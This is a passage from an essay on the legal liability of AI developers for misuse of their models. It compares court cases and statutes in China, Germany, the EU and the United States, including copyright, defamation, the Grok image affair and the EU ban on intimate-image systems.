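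Some Chinese lawyers would go further. In *Determining liability in first AI chatbot lawsuit*, Su argues that a companion chatbot could count as a product. Su says the Interim Measures are only administrative rules, so their use of the word "service" shouldn't decide the question for a court. Treating the chatbot as a product would help victims, who struggle to prove fault inside a complex system. But Su was writing about the death of a Florida teenager who had become attached to a chatbot, and the Hangzhou court also said that providers of healthcare, counselling or companionship services must take more care. For an error about a university campus, the fault test seems adequate.

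Liability is harder to decide when the same output is both inaccurate and illegal. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University who commented on the case, reads the duty on illegal content as a duty to achieve a result, so a provider is at fault as soon as its model produces such content. The duty on accuracy only requires reasonable efforts. Chinese rules class rumours that disturb public order as illegal content, so the supermarket knife attack that Doubao invented for Dong could fall under either duty. ByteDance's warnings and technical measures would probably have protected it under the accuracy duty, but under the duty on illegal content it would have been at fault as soon as Doubao wrote the story.

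Courts should prefer the second answer when a model has made something up. Whether a false story counts as an illegal rumour depends largely on whether someone publishes it and whether people panic, and the developer knows neither when the model writes it. The Alien Chat court could more easily treat the operators as producers of the output, because obscene text is illegal in China whatever the customer does with it.

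### Copyright cases and the duty of care

Copyright cases are a better test of how much care a Chinese company must take, because three of them involved cartoon characters and similar image services. The defendant platforms offered image generation to the public, so some may have been deployers rather than developers, but the Interim Measures treat both as providers.

In the Guangzhou case of February 2024, a user could get pictures of Ultraman just by typing the name. The court held that the company itself had infringed the owner's rights to copy and adapt the character. It ordered the company to prevent users from generating infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan of the 300,000 the owner had sought, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*.

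In Hangzhou, users supplied more of the infringing material. They uploaded Ultraman pictures and used the platform's tools to train a *LoRA*, a small add-on that teaches an existing image model a particular character or style. They could then publish the add-on for others to use. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributing to infringement, and a higher court upheld the decision that December. Ma and colleagues report that the court thought the platform should have known about the infringement and had failed to take the necessary measures. Hogan Lovells noted that the platform had made the pictures available for commercial gain. The platform had to delete the pictures and add-ons and pay 30,000 yuan.

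In a case with similar facts, a Shanghai court held a user liable in November 2025 but cleared the platform, which had a complaint channel. The user had trained an add-on on pictures of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Fights Break Sphere*, and published it. Other people could use the add-on to make close copies of the character with a variety of prompts.

Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, concludes from the Chinese cases that companies with more control and more commercial benefit owe a higher duty. That explains the Guangzhou result well, since the user supplied only a name and the company's system supplied the hero. It explains less of the difference between the Hangzhou and Shanghai results, because both platforms let users train and share add-ons. How each company dealt with infringement seems to have mattered more there.

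The awards are too small to change a large company's behaviour. The 30,000 yuan (about $4,200) in the Hangzhou case would pay for less than four hours of the $30,000-a-day filter in the earlier example. The court orders probably matter more, because a company that has to keep one character out of its output needs some kind of filter, which it can also use for other characters.

A later case from Hangzhou led to a larger award because the two companies involved had promoted the misuse. They ran a tool that wrote recommendation posts in the style of a well-known social media platform, whose rules require users to share real experiences. According to eHangzhou's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case* (2026), a user could enter a product's name and brand and get several hundred words of praise within seconds. The companies used names associated with the platform and encouraged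 customers to post the results there. The court found them careless in both how they ran the tool and the purpose it served, and ordered them to pay the platform 100,000 yuan for unfair competition.

That tool was hardly general-purpose any more. The developer of an ordinary chatbot that can also write fake hotel reviews is in a different position, because it neither advertised that use nor profited from it in particular. The case also shows that platforms are more likely than shoppers to sue over small deceptions, since a shopper misled by one fake review has little reason to go to court, while a platform may be harmed by thousands of them.

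### Who answers for a simple prompt in Germany

German courts have been more willing than the Hangzhou court to treat a chatbot's answer as the company's own act. In November 2025, a Munich regional court ruled on a claim by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, that ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA's lawyers had asked simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, and then asked for the chorus and verses. They used GPT-4 and custom chatbots built on GPT-4o, which they had described as experts in song lyrics and blocked from searching the web. The lyrics therefore came from the models, which had been trained on the songs.

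In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I held OpenAI liable for reproducing song lyrics, rejecting its defence that the user who types the request is responsible for the answer. The court reasoned that the company that runs the model controls the act of infringement. Control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but a simple prompt isn't enough. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, disclose how often it had done so and what it had earned, and compensate for the damage.

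OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and the case could eventually reach the EU's Court of Justice, according to MME (2026). The appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, when the same Munich court largely sided with GEMA against the AI music company Suno, as reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the music site laut.de. That ruling wasn't final either.

The distinction between output from simple prompts and output the user provokes works well when the unlawful material is already in the model. A person who asks for the words of a song contributes almost nothing to the infringement. But in a hoax, the unlawful part is the user's claim that the picture is real. So the Munich rule gives a good reason to sanction developers for copied lyrics and cartoon heroes, but little reason to sanction them for hoaxes and refund fraud.

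It also applies to false statements about real people and businesses. In June 2026 the same Munich court held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The feature had linked two Munich publishers to fraud and subscription traps after confusing them with companies that were dubious. Google argued that readers could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that the court replied that the summary was a new statement by Google and that readers had no sign it was unreliable. The court ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims, and Google said it would appeal.

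The Munich result is compatible with the Hangzhou ruling, in which warnings helped the company win, because the complainants were in different positions. The man in Hangzhou was the chatbot's user, who had seen the warnings and could check the answer. The Munich publishers had not used the service or agreed to anything, and warning other people that the summary may be wrong doesn't restore the publishers' reputation. Drafters can adopt both results by letting prominent warnings count against a complaint from the user, but not against one from someone the answer defames. A defamed person should at least be able to make the company correct the statement, even if the company was careful.

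### Why EU product liability law reaches so little

Unlike the Hangzhou court, the EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The directive still does little about low-stakes misuse, because it covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. It doesn't cover reputational damage or the money a shop loses by paying out on a fake photograph of rotten fruit, and only individuals can claim under it. An image editor that draws a convincing flood also isn't obviously defective, since its customers want it to do that.

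Product law will matter more when an AI product does physical damage or destroys files. If an AI assistant deleted a family's photographs, the family could have a claim against the developer. But that would be a malfunction, which product law was designed for, rather than a user's misuse of a working product.

The European Commission had proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in September 2022. It would still have required claimants to prove fault, but would have made that easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's failure had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and later did so.

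The withdrawal made less difference for small wrongs than it might seem. The proposal was not meant to cover harm that a person caused after considering information or advice from an AI system, so it would probably not have helped anyone harmed by a story like Dong's. Even with easier proof, a $20 claim would not be worth bringing. So in the EU, a developer's responsibility for low-stakes misuse depends on national law and on what regulators can enforce.

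### The EU ban on intimate-image systems

The clearest EU rule about developers and misuse is a new ban in Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added it. The ban began to apply only days ago, on 2 December 2026, so regulators and courts have had no time to interpret it.

Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A neighbouring provision does the same for child sexual abuse material. On its own, this wording would ban almost every powerful image editor, since most could be made to produce such a picture. Article 5(1a) therefore limits when a company breaks the ban.

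A provider in the Act's sense breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design makes such output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

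A deployer breaks the ban only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. Recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, says that the ban doesn't cover accidental output or a business's lawful use of a poorly safeguarded system. For example, a furniture shop that uses an AI editor to brighten photos of its sofas doesn't have to investigate whether the editor could also undress people in photos.

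The ban applies only to "reproducible" results, so a provider can't be sanctioned under it for a single strange picture that nobody can get the system to produce again. A regulator can test this by sending the same kind of request many times and counting how often the result recurs.

Applied to some invented cases, the rules would probably work like this.

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
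| A company sells an app for undressing people in photographs | Breaks the ban | Breaks it by using the app on someone who hasn't consented |
| A general editor undresses people on a plain request and has no filter | Breaks the ban | Breaks it only by using the editor for that purpose |
| A general editor has up-to-date filters, someone finds a trick, and the provider blocks it | Doesn't break the ban | Breaks it if a business used the trick to make such images |
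| Someone retrains an openly released system to remove its safeguards, then sells the result | The seller breaks the ban; the original provider probably doesn't | Breaks it only by using the new system for that purpose |
| An advertising agency's editor unexpectedly exposes a model in a swimwear picture | Breaks the ban only if the fault is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are missing | Doesn't break the ban |

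The ban mostly doesn't cover private users, because they aren't deployers under the Act. So only national law applies to a man who uses AI to turn a neighbour's photograph into a nude image for his own amusement. The ban also doesn't cover bikini pictures like many of those Grok generated.

### What makes a safeguard adequate

Recital 12 lists safeguards that a provider might use, including removing certain material from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, restricting some uses, detecting abuse, and letting people report it. The provider doesn't need all of them, but its measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood.

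That is softer than the article, which refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. Recitals help courts interpret a regulation but can't override it, so a company that relies on the softer phrase is taking a small risk. Still, "reliably" can't sensibly mean "always". If a filter fails once in a thousand attempts, someone who tries a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. In a service with 5,000 abusive requests a day, the same filter would let through about five.

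A provider's duties also depend on how much control it keeps over its system. The recital suggests that a provider that runs its system on its own website could track and report methods of misuse, as long as it complies with privacy law. If a provider has released its system openly, it must make the corrections that are reasonable for that kind of release.

This is fair to a developer whose safeguards only an expert could remove. The outcome is less clear when removal is easy, as with some open image generators that have come with a separate filter users can switch off by changing a line or two of code. Such a change hardly seems a "significant technical modification", so the provider could break the ban even though somebody else disabled the filter. The ban also refers to AI systems, while the AI Act treats a bare model as a component of a system. A developer that publishes only the model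 may be able to argue that the ban doesn't apply.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation based in Berlin and Zurich, had argued for a similar rule while lawmakers were negotiating. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, supported the ban but argued that making a company liable for "every conceivable use" of its product would cause serious problems, because nobody can guarantee that users won't find a way around a safeguard. They wanted sanctions only for companies that fail to take adequate precautions. If a third party removes the safeguards and builds something new, they wanted that party to be liable.

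Their premise is right, but it doesn't rule out every form of strict liability, because a company can pay for harm it couldn't have prevented. If five abusive images a day got through and each did $500 of harm, the developer would owe $2,500 a day, which a large company could afford. The argument is much stronger against a ban, because a company can't comply with a ban by paying for the damage. If a single success by a determined user were enough to break the rule, the only safe course would be to withdraw the product from everyone.

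Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann use "considerable effort" to describe circumvention that shouldn't count against a company, but the effort required can fall quickly. The first person to find a trick may need a week, while others can then copy it from a forum in a minute. A safeguard may therefore become inadequate within days, which is why the duty to correct reported misuse is so important.

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also wanted editing tools to obtain consent from every real person depicted, except in art and satire. That goes too far for a general tool, because someone brightening a wedding photograph would need permission from all the guests. Under the final regulation, only systems whose purpose is to make intimate material are expected to be able to collect and demonstrate consent.

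### Could the same rule cover milder harms?

The structure of the EU ban suits low-stakes misuse in some ways, because it holds the developer responsible for what it built and promoted, and the business that uses the tool responsible for its own purpose. But lawmakers limited the ban to intimate images and child sexual abuse material, and in the recitals they justified the interference with free expression and business by calling the bans "closely tailored".

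One reason for the limit is that a breach of Article 5 exposes a company to the AI Act's highest fines, which would be disproportionate for a tool that made a fake photograph of a broken vase. Another is that a filter can often recognise a forbidden intimate image by checking for nudity and a real person's photograph, though it can't verify consent. A fake image of a flood, by contrast, looks the same whether the user is making a film, illustrating a lesson or trying to frighten a town, because most of the falsehood lies in what the user later says about it.

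If the missing-safeguard test covered flood pictures, every capable image editor would fail its first part, since a realistic flood picture is foreseeable and reproducible. Developers would then have to refuse many lawful requests to show that they had adequate safeguards. If one flood picture in a hundred is for a hoax, and each lawful one is worth $0.50 to the person who asks for it, refusing them all would block 99 lawful pictures, worth about $50, for each hoax. Even if the filter cost nothing to run, refusal would be worthwhile only if the average hoax did at least that much harm, and many do less.

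The intended-purpose test extends more easily to milder harms. It covers an app marketed with the promise of "damage photos that get your money back", and it places no burden on honest developers. The AI Act defines intended purpose partly by the provider's promotional material, so a company couldn't escape the test by forbidding fraud in its terms. The Hangzhou court reached a similar result against the makers of the recommendation-post tool without a new statute.

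For a general tool, the better model is Article 14 of China's Interim Measures, which requires developers to act on misuse they discover, with two changes. Drafters should define the misuse narrowly, so that the duty can't be used to remove true but unwelcome reports. They should also let a developer leave a function alone if the burden of fixing it, including the loss of lawful uses, would outweigh the harm from the misuse. Suppose a shopping platform tells a developer that people are using its one-tap "rotten fruit" effect for false refund claims. The developer could remove the effect or put a visible mark on its results, and would break the rule only if it did nothing when the benefit of at least one of these steps outweighed its burden.

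## When to sanction the developer: the United States

In China, a developer that discovers misuse of its model has to act on it, but American copyright law requires much less of a company that knows its customers are infringing. In March 2026 the Supreme Court held that Cox Communications, an internet provider, wasn't liable for its customers' music piracy. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices over two years, and it had closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement.

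Congress has never set out what an AI developer owes to the people its users harm, so courts rely on older law. They ask whether Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields the developer, whether the developer contributed to the user's wrong closely enough to share liability, and whether it designed the tool carelessly or sold a defective one. Some states have passed AI statutes, and the White House wants Congress to override many of them.

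### Section 230 and text a model writes

Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. If someone libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the author but not Meta. A content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so a company has no protection for material it helped to create. Section 230 also has no effect on federal copyright law, so it doesn't protect a developer from a film studio's copyright claim.

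Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, lost its Section 230 protection because it made users state protected characteristics in a drop-down menu. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* explains that the appeals court saw this requirement as a material contribution to discriminatory content, and argues that chatbot output falls outside Section 230 too. A chatbot usually contributes far more than a menu, since it composes every sentence of its answer. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that the law doesn't protect the company behind a chatbot, according to Reason. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought the protection "almost certainly" didn't extend to AI-generated content, and pointed out that the chatbot company Character.AI had not raised Section 230 in a lawsuit against it.

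The argument for protecting the developer is reasonable when the user supplies most of the content. Someone who has a chatbot translate a false rumour into Spanish is the source of the rumour, and the chatbot has contributed little more than a word processor would. The developer's protection should therefore shrink as the model contributes more of the content.

A federal court in California came close to this view in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over scam advertisements on Meta's services. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) dates the decision to 24 March 2026. Meta's AI tool offers advertisers several versions of an advertisement. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, report that the court found it plausible that a version with text or images chosen entirely by the algorithm was Meta's own creation. They call the conclusion unprecedented. But the court was only deciding whether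 the suit could go ahead, so it took the plaintiffs' claims as true, and the lawyers note that the ruling doesn't bind other courts.

Another ruling makes Section 230 less useful even to companies it protects. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed Meta's immediate appeal after a lower court refused it that protection. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, object that the law's main value was getting bad cases thrown out as early as possible. A company in those states may now have to defend a case to the end before an appeals court considers whether Section 230 applied, and when each misuse does $20 of harm, the legal bill matters far more than the damages.

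A developer without Section 230 immunity isn't automatically liable, because the person suing still needs a valid claim. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025, although OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230. The judge found that the journalist had not believed the answer, that OpenAI had warned users about errors, and that Walters had shown neither fault nor harm.

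That looks inconsistent with the Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, in which general awareness that AI makes mistakes didn't protect Google. The audiences explain much of the difference, since one sceptical journalist read the story about Walters, while Google showed its false summary to people searching for the publishers. In a Delaware case closer to Munich's, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its AI. He also claims that Google deliberately engineered bias against him, and says the chatbot told him so. A chatbot's account of its developer's motives is poor evidence, since it could have made that up as well. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge, Adams, left the new legal issues undecided in July 2026.

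### From the video recorder to Cox

American law on helping someone else infringe copyright comes mostly from three Supreme Court cases, which Ochoa (2026) describes in detail in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*.

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because customers used it to copy broadcasts. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It held that selling copying equipment isn't contributory infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial non-infringing uses, and that recording a programme to watch later was such a use. Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, and it couldn't have known which of them were infringing.

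In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the defendants gave away file-sharing software that people used mainly to copy music and films. The software had lawful uses, but the Court held that these didn't protect a company that meant its product for infringement. The justices relied on three kinds of evidence of that intent. The defendants had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that had shut down after losing in court. They had made no attempt to filter infringing files, and they earned more from advertising the more people used the software. The lack of a filter would not have been enough alone.

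A jury awarded record companies $1 billion because Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing copyright. The Supreme Court heard the case, *Cox v. Sony*, in December 2025, and all nine justices ruled for Cox (SCOTUSblog, *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider contributes to infringement only if it intends its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, meaning one with no substantial lawful use.

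| Case | What the company supplied | When the company is liable for users' copying | A general image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sony* (1984) | Video recorders | Not for selling a product capable of substantial lawful use | Safe if the developer does no more than offer it |
| *Grokster* (2005) | File-sharing software | If it took active steps to promote infringement | Liable if the developer advertises copying |
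| *Cox* (2026) | Internet access | Only if it induced infringement or tailored the service to it | Safe even if the developer knows that some users infringe |

Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but not the reasoning. They would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, which requires an intent to help that a court can sometimes infer from what the company knew. Cox knew only that someone using a particular connection had infringed, perhaps a teenager or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password, whereas an image service knows which account asked for Spider-Man and what image it received. Under the concurrence, a developer that kept serving a subscriber who requested only such images might be liable, but the majority's rule would also require that the developer had encouraged the subscriber.

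One advantage of the majority's rule is that a developer can now study misuse without making its legal position much worse. When knowledge could create liability, a company had some reason not to look at what its users were doing. However, a developer now also has less reason to act on what it finds.

In *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, Magnani predicted profound implications for generative AI companies, and some followed within months. The New York Times and other publishers gave up their claim that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. In August 2026 a judge permanently dismissed that claim and refused to let two of the newspapers add new theories against Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026).

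Claims about specific conduct have done better. The chipmaker NVIDIA argued that its toolkit for training language models was as general as Cox's internet service. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* explains that the claim against NVIDIA survived because the toolkit allegedly included scripts that found and downloaded The Pile, a dataset containing copyrighted books. The court looked at the scripts rather than the whole toolkit. A court taking a similar approach to an image editor would consider a one-tap effect or template that the developer built for a particular misuse separately from the editor itself.

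### Disney against Midjourney

Most copyright suits against AI companies have concerned training data. In 2025, however, Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued the image service Midjourney and the Chinese video company MiniMax over what their models produce (Bloomberg Government, *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, 2025). A subscriber types a character's name and gets a picture of the character.

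The studios can accuse an AI company of infringement in three ways. *Direct infringement* means the company made the copy itself, and it requires neither knowledge nor intent. *Contributory infringement* means the subscriber made the copy and the company induced the infringement or tailored its service to it. *Vicarious infringement* means the company profited directly from the subscriber's copying and could have supervised the subscriber. Cox left the rules on direct and vicarious infringement formally unchanged.

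The dispute over direct infringement is about who makes the picture. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that when a cable customer pressed "record" on a remote recorder, the customer made the copy, not the cable company. Midjourney can argue the same about a subscriber who types a prompt. But the cable customer chose a programme and got exactly that, while an image model supplies the face, the costume and the pose. The studios alleged that MiniMax's results often contained costumes and background details that nobody had requested. The Munich court reasoned similarly about song lyrics, and I see no good answer to this argument when the prompt is only a name.

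MiniMax's advertising hurt its defense against contributory infringement. The company marketed its Hailuo service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", showed the studios' superheroes in its advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote the service with more of these characters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). Offit Kurman reports that it also sponsored tutorials, including one on making a clip of Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in a park. On 22 May 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, finding that the studios had plausibly alleged inducement. Their contributory claim therefore survived Cox, and their direct claims also went forward.

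Midjourney's case is older and has moved more slowly. Disney and Universal filed their complaint on 11 June 2025 (Disney, Universal and Midjourney, *Joint Rule 26(f) Report*, 2025), and the court later joined it with a suit by Warner Bros. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, relying on Cox and arguing that the studios hadn't alleged any affirmative encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims*, 2026). The studios answered that their complaints were full of allegations about Midjourney's intent and that the motion didn't address vicarious infringement (MLex, *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney*, 2026). Midjourney replied that the studios were relying partly on the conduct of third parties (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*,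 2026).

Judge Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a plan for Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers all the images and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model. So Midjourney could win its motion and still face a trial over whether it infringed directly.

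To win the vicarious claim, the studios must show that Midjourney profits from infringement and can control it. An appeals court had already rejected a vicarious claim against Cox because customers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed. Midjourney also sells subscriptions, so the studios will probably have to show that some people subscribe because they can get Disney characters. Control should be easier to prove, since Midjourney runs the model and could block a list of names.

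### Fake reviews and false labels

A user who fakes a refund photograph isn't infringing copyright, so courts would apply the general law on helping someone commit a wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court refused to hold social networks liable for a terrorist attack merely because they had served the group behind it on the same terms as everyone else. If that wasn't enough for liability, selling an image editor to someone who fakes refund claims surely isn't.

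Trademark law remains stricter than copyright law. Under a 1982 Supreme Court decision, a company is liable if it keeps supplying someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing a trademark. Ochoa notes that the Court rejected almost the same test for copyright in Cox, and expects defendants to challenge it. For now, a developer takes a bigger risk by ignoring a complaint about a user making fake luxury labels than by ignoring a copyright complaint about Spider-Man.

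In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving its customers the means to deceive people with fake reviews. One of Rytr's functions turned a few words into a long product review containing details the customer had never supplied. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the function. In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the settlement order, concluding that it had not shown a breach of the law in its complaint and that the order burdened AI innovation. Commissioners who had opposed the case from the start argued that a tool with lawful uses doesn't become illegal because some customers might lie with it.

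They were right about a general writing assistant, but their argument is weaker for a function that only writes customer reviews and invents the customer's experience. The recommendation-post tool in the Hangzhou case was a similar product, though its makers, unlike Rytr, had also encouraged customers to post the results on a platform that forbade such posts.

### When careless design is the developer's own wrong

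A negligence claim avoids the rules on helping someone else, because it concerns the developer's own alleged carelessness. Under Judge Learned Hand's classic 1947 test, a party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden would have been less than the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. This is the same comparison as in the image filter calculation, except that a court makes it afterwards for a single accident.

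A federal court in Florida applied negligence law to a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who died after becoming attached to a companion character. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court found that the companies plausibly owed a duty of care because the risks of humanlike chatbots were foreseeable. It also allowed claims that treated the app as a defective product. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was careless.

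A developer is harder to hold responsible for a crime that a user chose to commit. A widow is suing OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which she says ChatGPT helped the killer plan. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what he intended and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). She responds that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

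Low-stakes cases usually fail well before that point. American courts rarely require a company to protect strangers from another person's deliberate wrongdoing, unless the company has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer, or has made the danger worse. They also rarely award compensation for a purely financial loss when the careless party had no contract with the victim. A seller who refunds 160 yuan for good fruit has lost only money, and has no contract with the company that made the image editor.

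### The Grok affair

xAI's problems with Grok began in late December 2025 with an ordinary function on a popular platform. The two best counts of the sexualised images that followed roughly agree. The New York Times's estimate comes to about 200,000 a day, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate's to about 270,000. The Times figure is safer to use as a minimum.

Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote on 3 January 2026 that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, which would have left responsibility entirely with users. But xAI could also restrict Grok itself. Around 9 January it limited image requests in public replies to paying subscribers, which made users easier to identify but didn't stop them. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people into bikinis or similar clothing,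 for any user. It also said it would block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok some weeks later still got sexualised pictures from most of their requests.

Those changes make it hard for xAI to claim that it had no workable alternative. A plaintiff normally can't use a later repair to prove that a company was careless, because judges don't want to discourage repairs, but can use it to prove that the repair was possible if the company denies that.

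Comparing costs and benefits also favours the plaintiffs. A filter that stopped 70% of 200,000 images a day would have prevented 140,000. The filter in the earlier example cost $55,000 a day, including the value of the lawful requests it blocked, and it screened about twenty times as many requests as the number of images Grok was posting. Even at that cost, it would have been worthwhile if the average image did at least about 40 cents of harm. Some of the images were of adults who wanted them, but that doesn't change the result much.

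Several kinds of claimant went after the company:

- California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January and two days later demanded that xAI stop creating and distributing non-consensual intimate images. Later that month, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI jointly.
- Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued in New York in January, alleging among other things that Grok's design was defective. xAI countersued, saying that its terms of service required her to sue in Texas. Other women brought class actions.
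- Baltimore sued in March under its consumer protection law.

xAI has also gone on the offensive, with its July lawsuits against one of its users and against Minnesota's nudification law. Suing a user is consistent with Musk's position in January, though one defendant can't answer for 200,000 images a day.

The European Commission is investigating how X handled the risks of adding Grok, rather than individual images, and could fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Ireland's data protection regulator opened a separate inquiry in February into how X had used Europeans' personal data to make the images. American plaintiffs, by contrast, have to fit the same events into laws on defective products, nuisance and consumer protection.

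### What state laws require

Texas protects developers most. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a developer breaks the law if it makes or distributes a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The Act also prohibits systems intended to encourage crime or self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. A company isn't liable for someone else's prohibited use of its system.

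"Sole intent" is too demanding a standard, because the maker of an undressing app could add a function for trying on jackets and say the app had two purposes. Other states have used wording that is harder to evade.

| State | What makes the developer liable | A general editor that some users abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Sole intent to produce the prohibited images | Not liable |
| Tennessee | A tool whose primary purpose or function is to copy people's likeness or voice without permission | Not liable |
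| California | A service whose primary purpose is sexual deepfakes; also companies that keep supplying one after receiving evidence | Not liable, unless the developer supplies such a service |
| Minnesota | Offering nudification technology | Possibly liable |

Tennessee's law matters most for low-stakes misuse, because it isn't limited to sexual images. It would cover an app sold for putting singers' voices on fake recordings, and might cover one that puts celebrities into sales videos. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, presumes that a company is knowingly involved if it keeps supplying a deepfake pornography service for more than 30 days after receiving evidence about it. That could apply to a developer that sells such a service access to its model.

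An early version of Minnesota's bill, from 2025, would have banned anyone who controlled an image service from letting users nudify a picture, with penalties of up to $500,000 for each use and no need to prove intent. Under that wording, the provider of a general image editor with good filters would break the law whenever a user got around them. The EU's ban is better designed, because the provider of a general-purpose tool breaks it only if its safeguards are inadequate. A rule that a careful company can obey is also easier to defend under the First Amendment than one that could push it to withdraw a lawful editor from the whole state.

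### Overriding the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funding. An executive order can't override state laws, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to do so. Its proposal would stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, while leaving general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety in place.

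Supporters of a liability shield can argue that the user is responsible for the wrong and that fifty different state rules would burden developers. A developer may follow the strictest rule everywhere and refuse requests that are lawful in other states. Liability for other people's conduct also falls hardest on companies that release their models openly, since they can't monitor how the models are used afterwards.

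The objection is that a third party requested every one of Grok's images. Read literally, a shield for "third-party conduct" could protect a company that did nothing about hundreds of thousands of public requests to undress women, unless a court decided that posting the results was the company's own conduct. The shield would also remove the developer's reason to adopt a cheap safeguard when users have no money or can't be traced, which is when a safeguard is most useful.

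Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would protect developers more narrowly, from civil suits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products for clients. In return, developers would have to publish how their models work and where they fail, and they would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. This suits cases of careless reliance fairly well, since professionals can check the output and the published information would help them do so. The bill would not help a tenant who represents herself. In September, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley took the opposite approach with the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers for defective design.

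A broad shield would change little for low-stakes misuse, because the law already protects the maker of the image editor in most of these cases. The shield would matter mainly for sexual images and dangerous chatbots, where the case for protecting developers is weakest.

### Cases that leave the developer alone

American courts would probably treat the common kinds of misuse like this.

| Misuse | Developer's position | Reason |
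|---|---|---|
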